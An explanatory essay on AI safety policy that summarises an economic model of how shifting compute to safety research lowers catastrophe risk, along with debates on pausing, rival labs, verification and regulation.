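Without a firm commitment to safety research, developers could spend most of a delay on other work. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. Anthropic estimated that in one week of 2026, only about 6% of its research computing power went to safety.

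### A model of who pays for safety research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how a developer might free up computing power for more safety research. In the model, the developer normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model assumes that the developer goes from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't claim to have estimated either.

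The danger in any month is:

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from having a model of a given capability for a month, k is the risk from each step up in capability, and speed is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later danger. Slower development gives S more time to grow but adds months of exposure to h. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the whole period.

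In Gan's main case, customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from services during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, while capability research continues at full speed. The result depends on when the safety research happens.

| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the rise in capability, then 5% | 52% |
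| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51% |

Early safety research does more good because it reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also give up less for it, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the last plan in the table reduces it to 14%. The plan removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases, lowering H from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The model calculates the fraction removed, but the starting probability is an assumption.

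The fraction also depends on assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is again based on the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also assumes that half of the normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, that the other half has diminishing returns, and that safety knowledge never loses its value as models improve. Finally, Gan assumes that safety research doesn't speed up capability research and that a regulator can tell the two apart.

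The most important assumption may be that the danger ends after the 18 months. When Gan let the danger continue, a plan with constant shares and the same cost to customers still left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model also includes only one developer, and represents a rival only as a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late.

If capability research takes more than about 64% of the computing power, Gan finds it better to slow that research than to take computing power from customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure would favour slowing capability research, but it also includes free users and other internal work.

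Slowing capability research also matters more when society accepts a greater loss of services. If that loss is six times as large, taking computing power only from customers reduces the risk from 75% to 30%. Slowing capability research as well reduces it to 21% and delays no advance by more than three months.

### Whether rivals would overtake

If OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. Rodriguez points out that a rival would gain more if its AI could do all of its research. At three times the present speed, it would gain three months. A developer that pauses alone would therefore fall further behind as research becomes more automated, which is a reason to reach agreements early.

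A developer with a long lead can delay somewhat without losing it. In the AI Futures Project's example, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so a delay of six weeks would shorten the lead only slightly, but a delay of several years would eliminate it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, examines when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a limit on delay.

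Amodei worries mainly about authoritarian states. He wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while seeking agreement with China on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly to losing the race or to stopping at all.

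Any such agreement depends on verification. Gan cites research suggesting that inspectors could monitor chips to check large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents such measures as worth taking despite uncertainty about how fast AI will advance. Verification research would help with either a ban or a slowdown, and people who favour neither have little reason to oppose it.

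### What waiting costs

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he takes the harm of delay personally.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. As a rough calculation, suppose that more capable AI would end these deaths, and that delaying deployment by a year would postpone this by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. People who think the risk is far higher than that, and that delay would reduce it, will think the delay is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of this risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

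The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of delay, because a pause in building new models wouldn't take away the existing ones. Rodriguez argues that people have barely begun to use current models in science and medicine. But delay has other risks. AI may be one of the best defences against attackers who use AI. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, developers may also pass through dangerous levels of capability faster once it ends.

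Making the refund agent wait for a solution to alignment would be hard to justify. During the delay, customers would lose refunds that the agent could have obtained for them. Its mistakes pose no extinction risk, and the harm they do is limited and mostly reversible.

### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that AI companies should not decide for themselves whether deployment should wait for the research. Karpf accepts that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei's concern about the risks didn't stop Anthropic from preparing to go public. Bank supervisors have influence because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without similar government power over AI companies, Karpf expects the companies to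 capture their evaluators, as Enron did its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Amodei agrees that the public shouldn't rely on companies to regulate themselves. In June, he called for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. In November, he said that states should mostly remain free to go further than any federal law, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

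Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as saying that Anthropic's lobbying has not matched these essays. The only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's proposals and suggests writing them into a strong bill to see whether Anthropic supports it.

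Even a well-designed law would depend on the research, because an agency with the power to block a model has to know which test results to believe. For now, it would get most of those results from the developer that wants to release the model.
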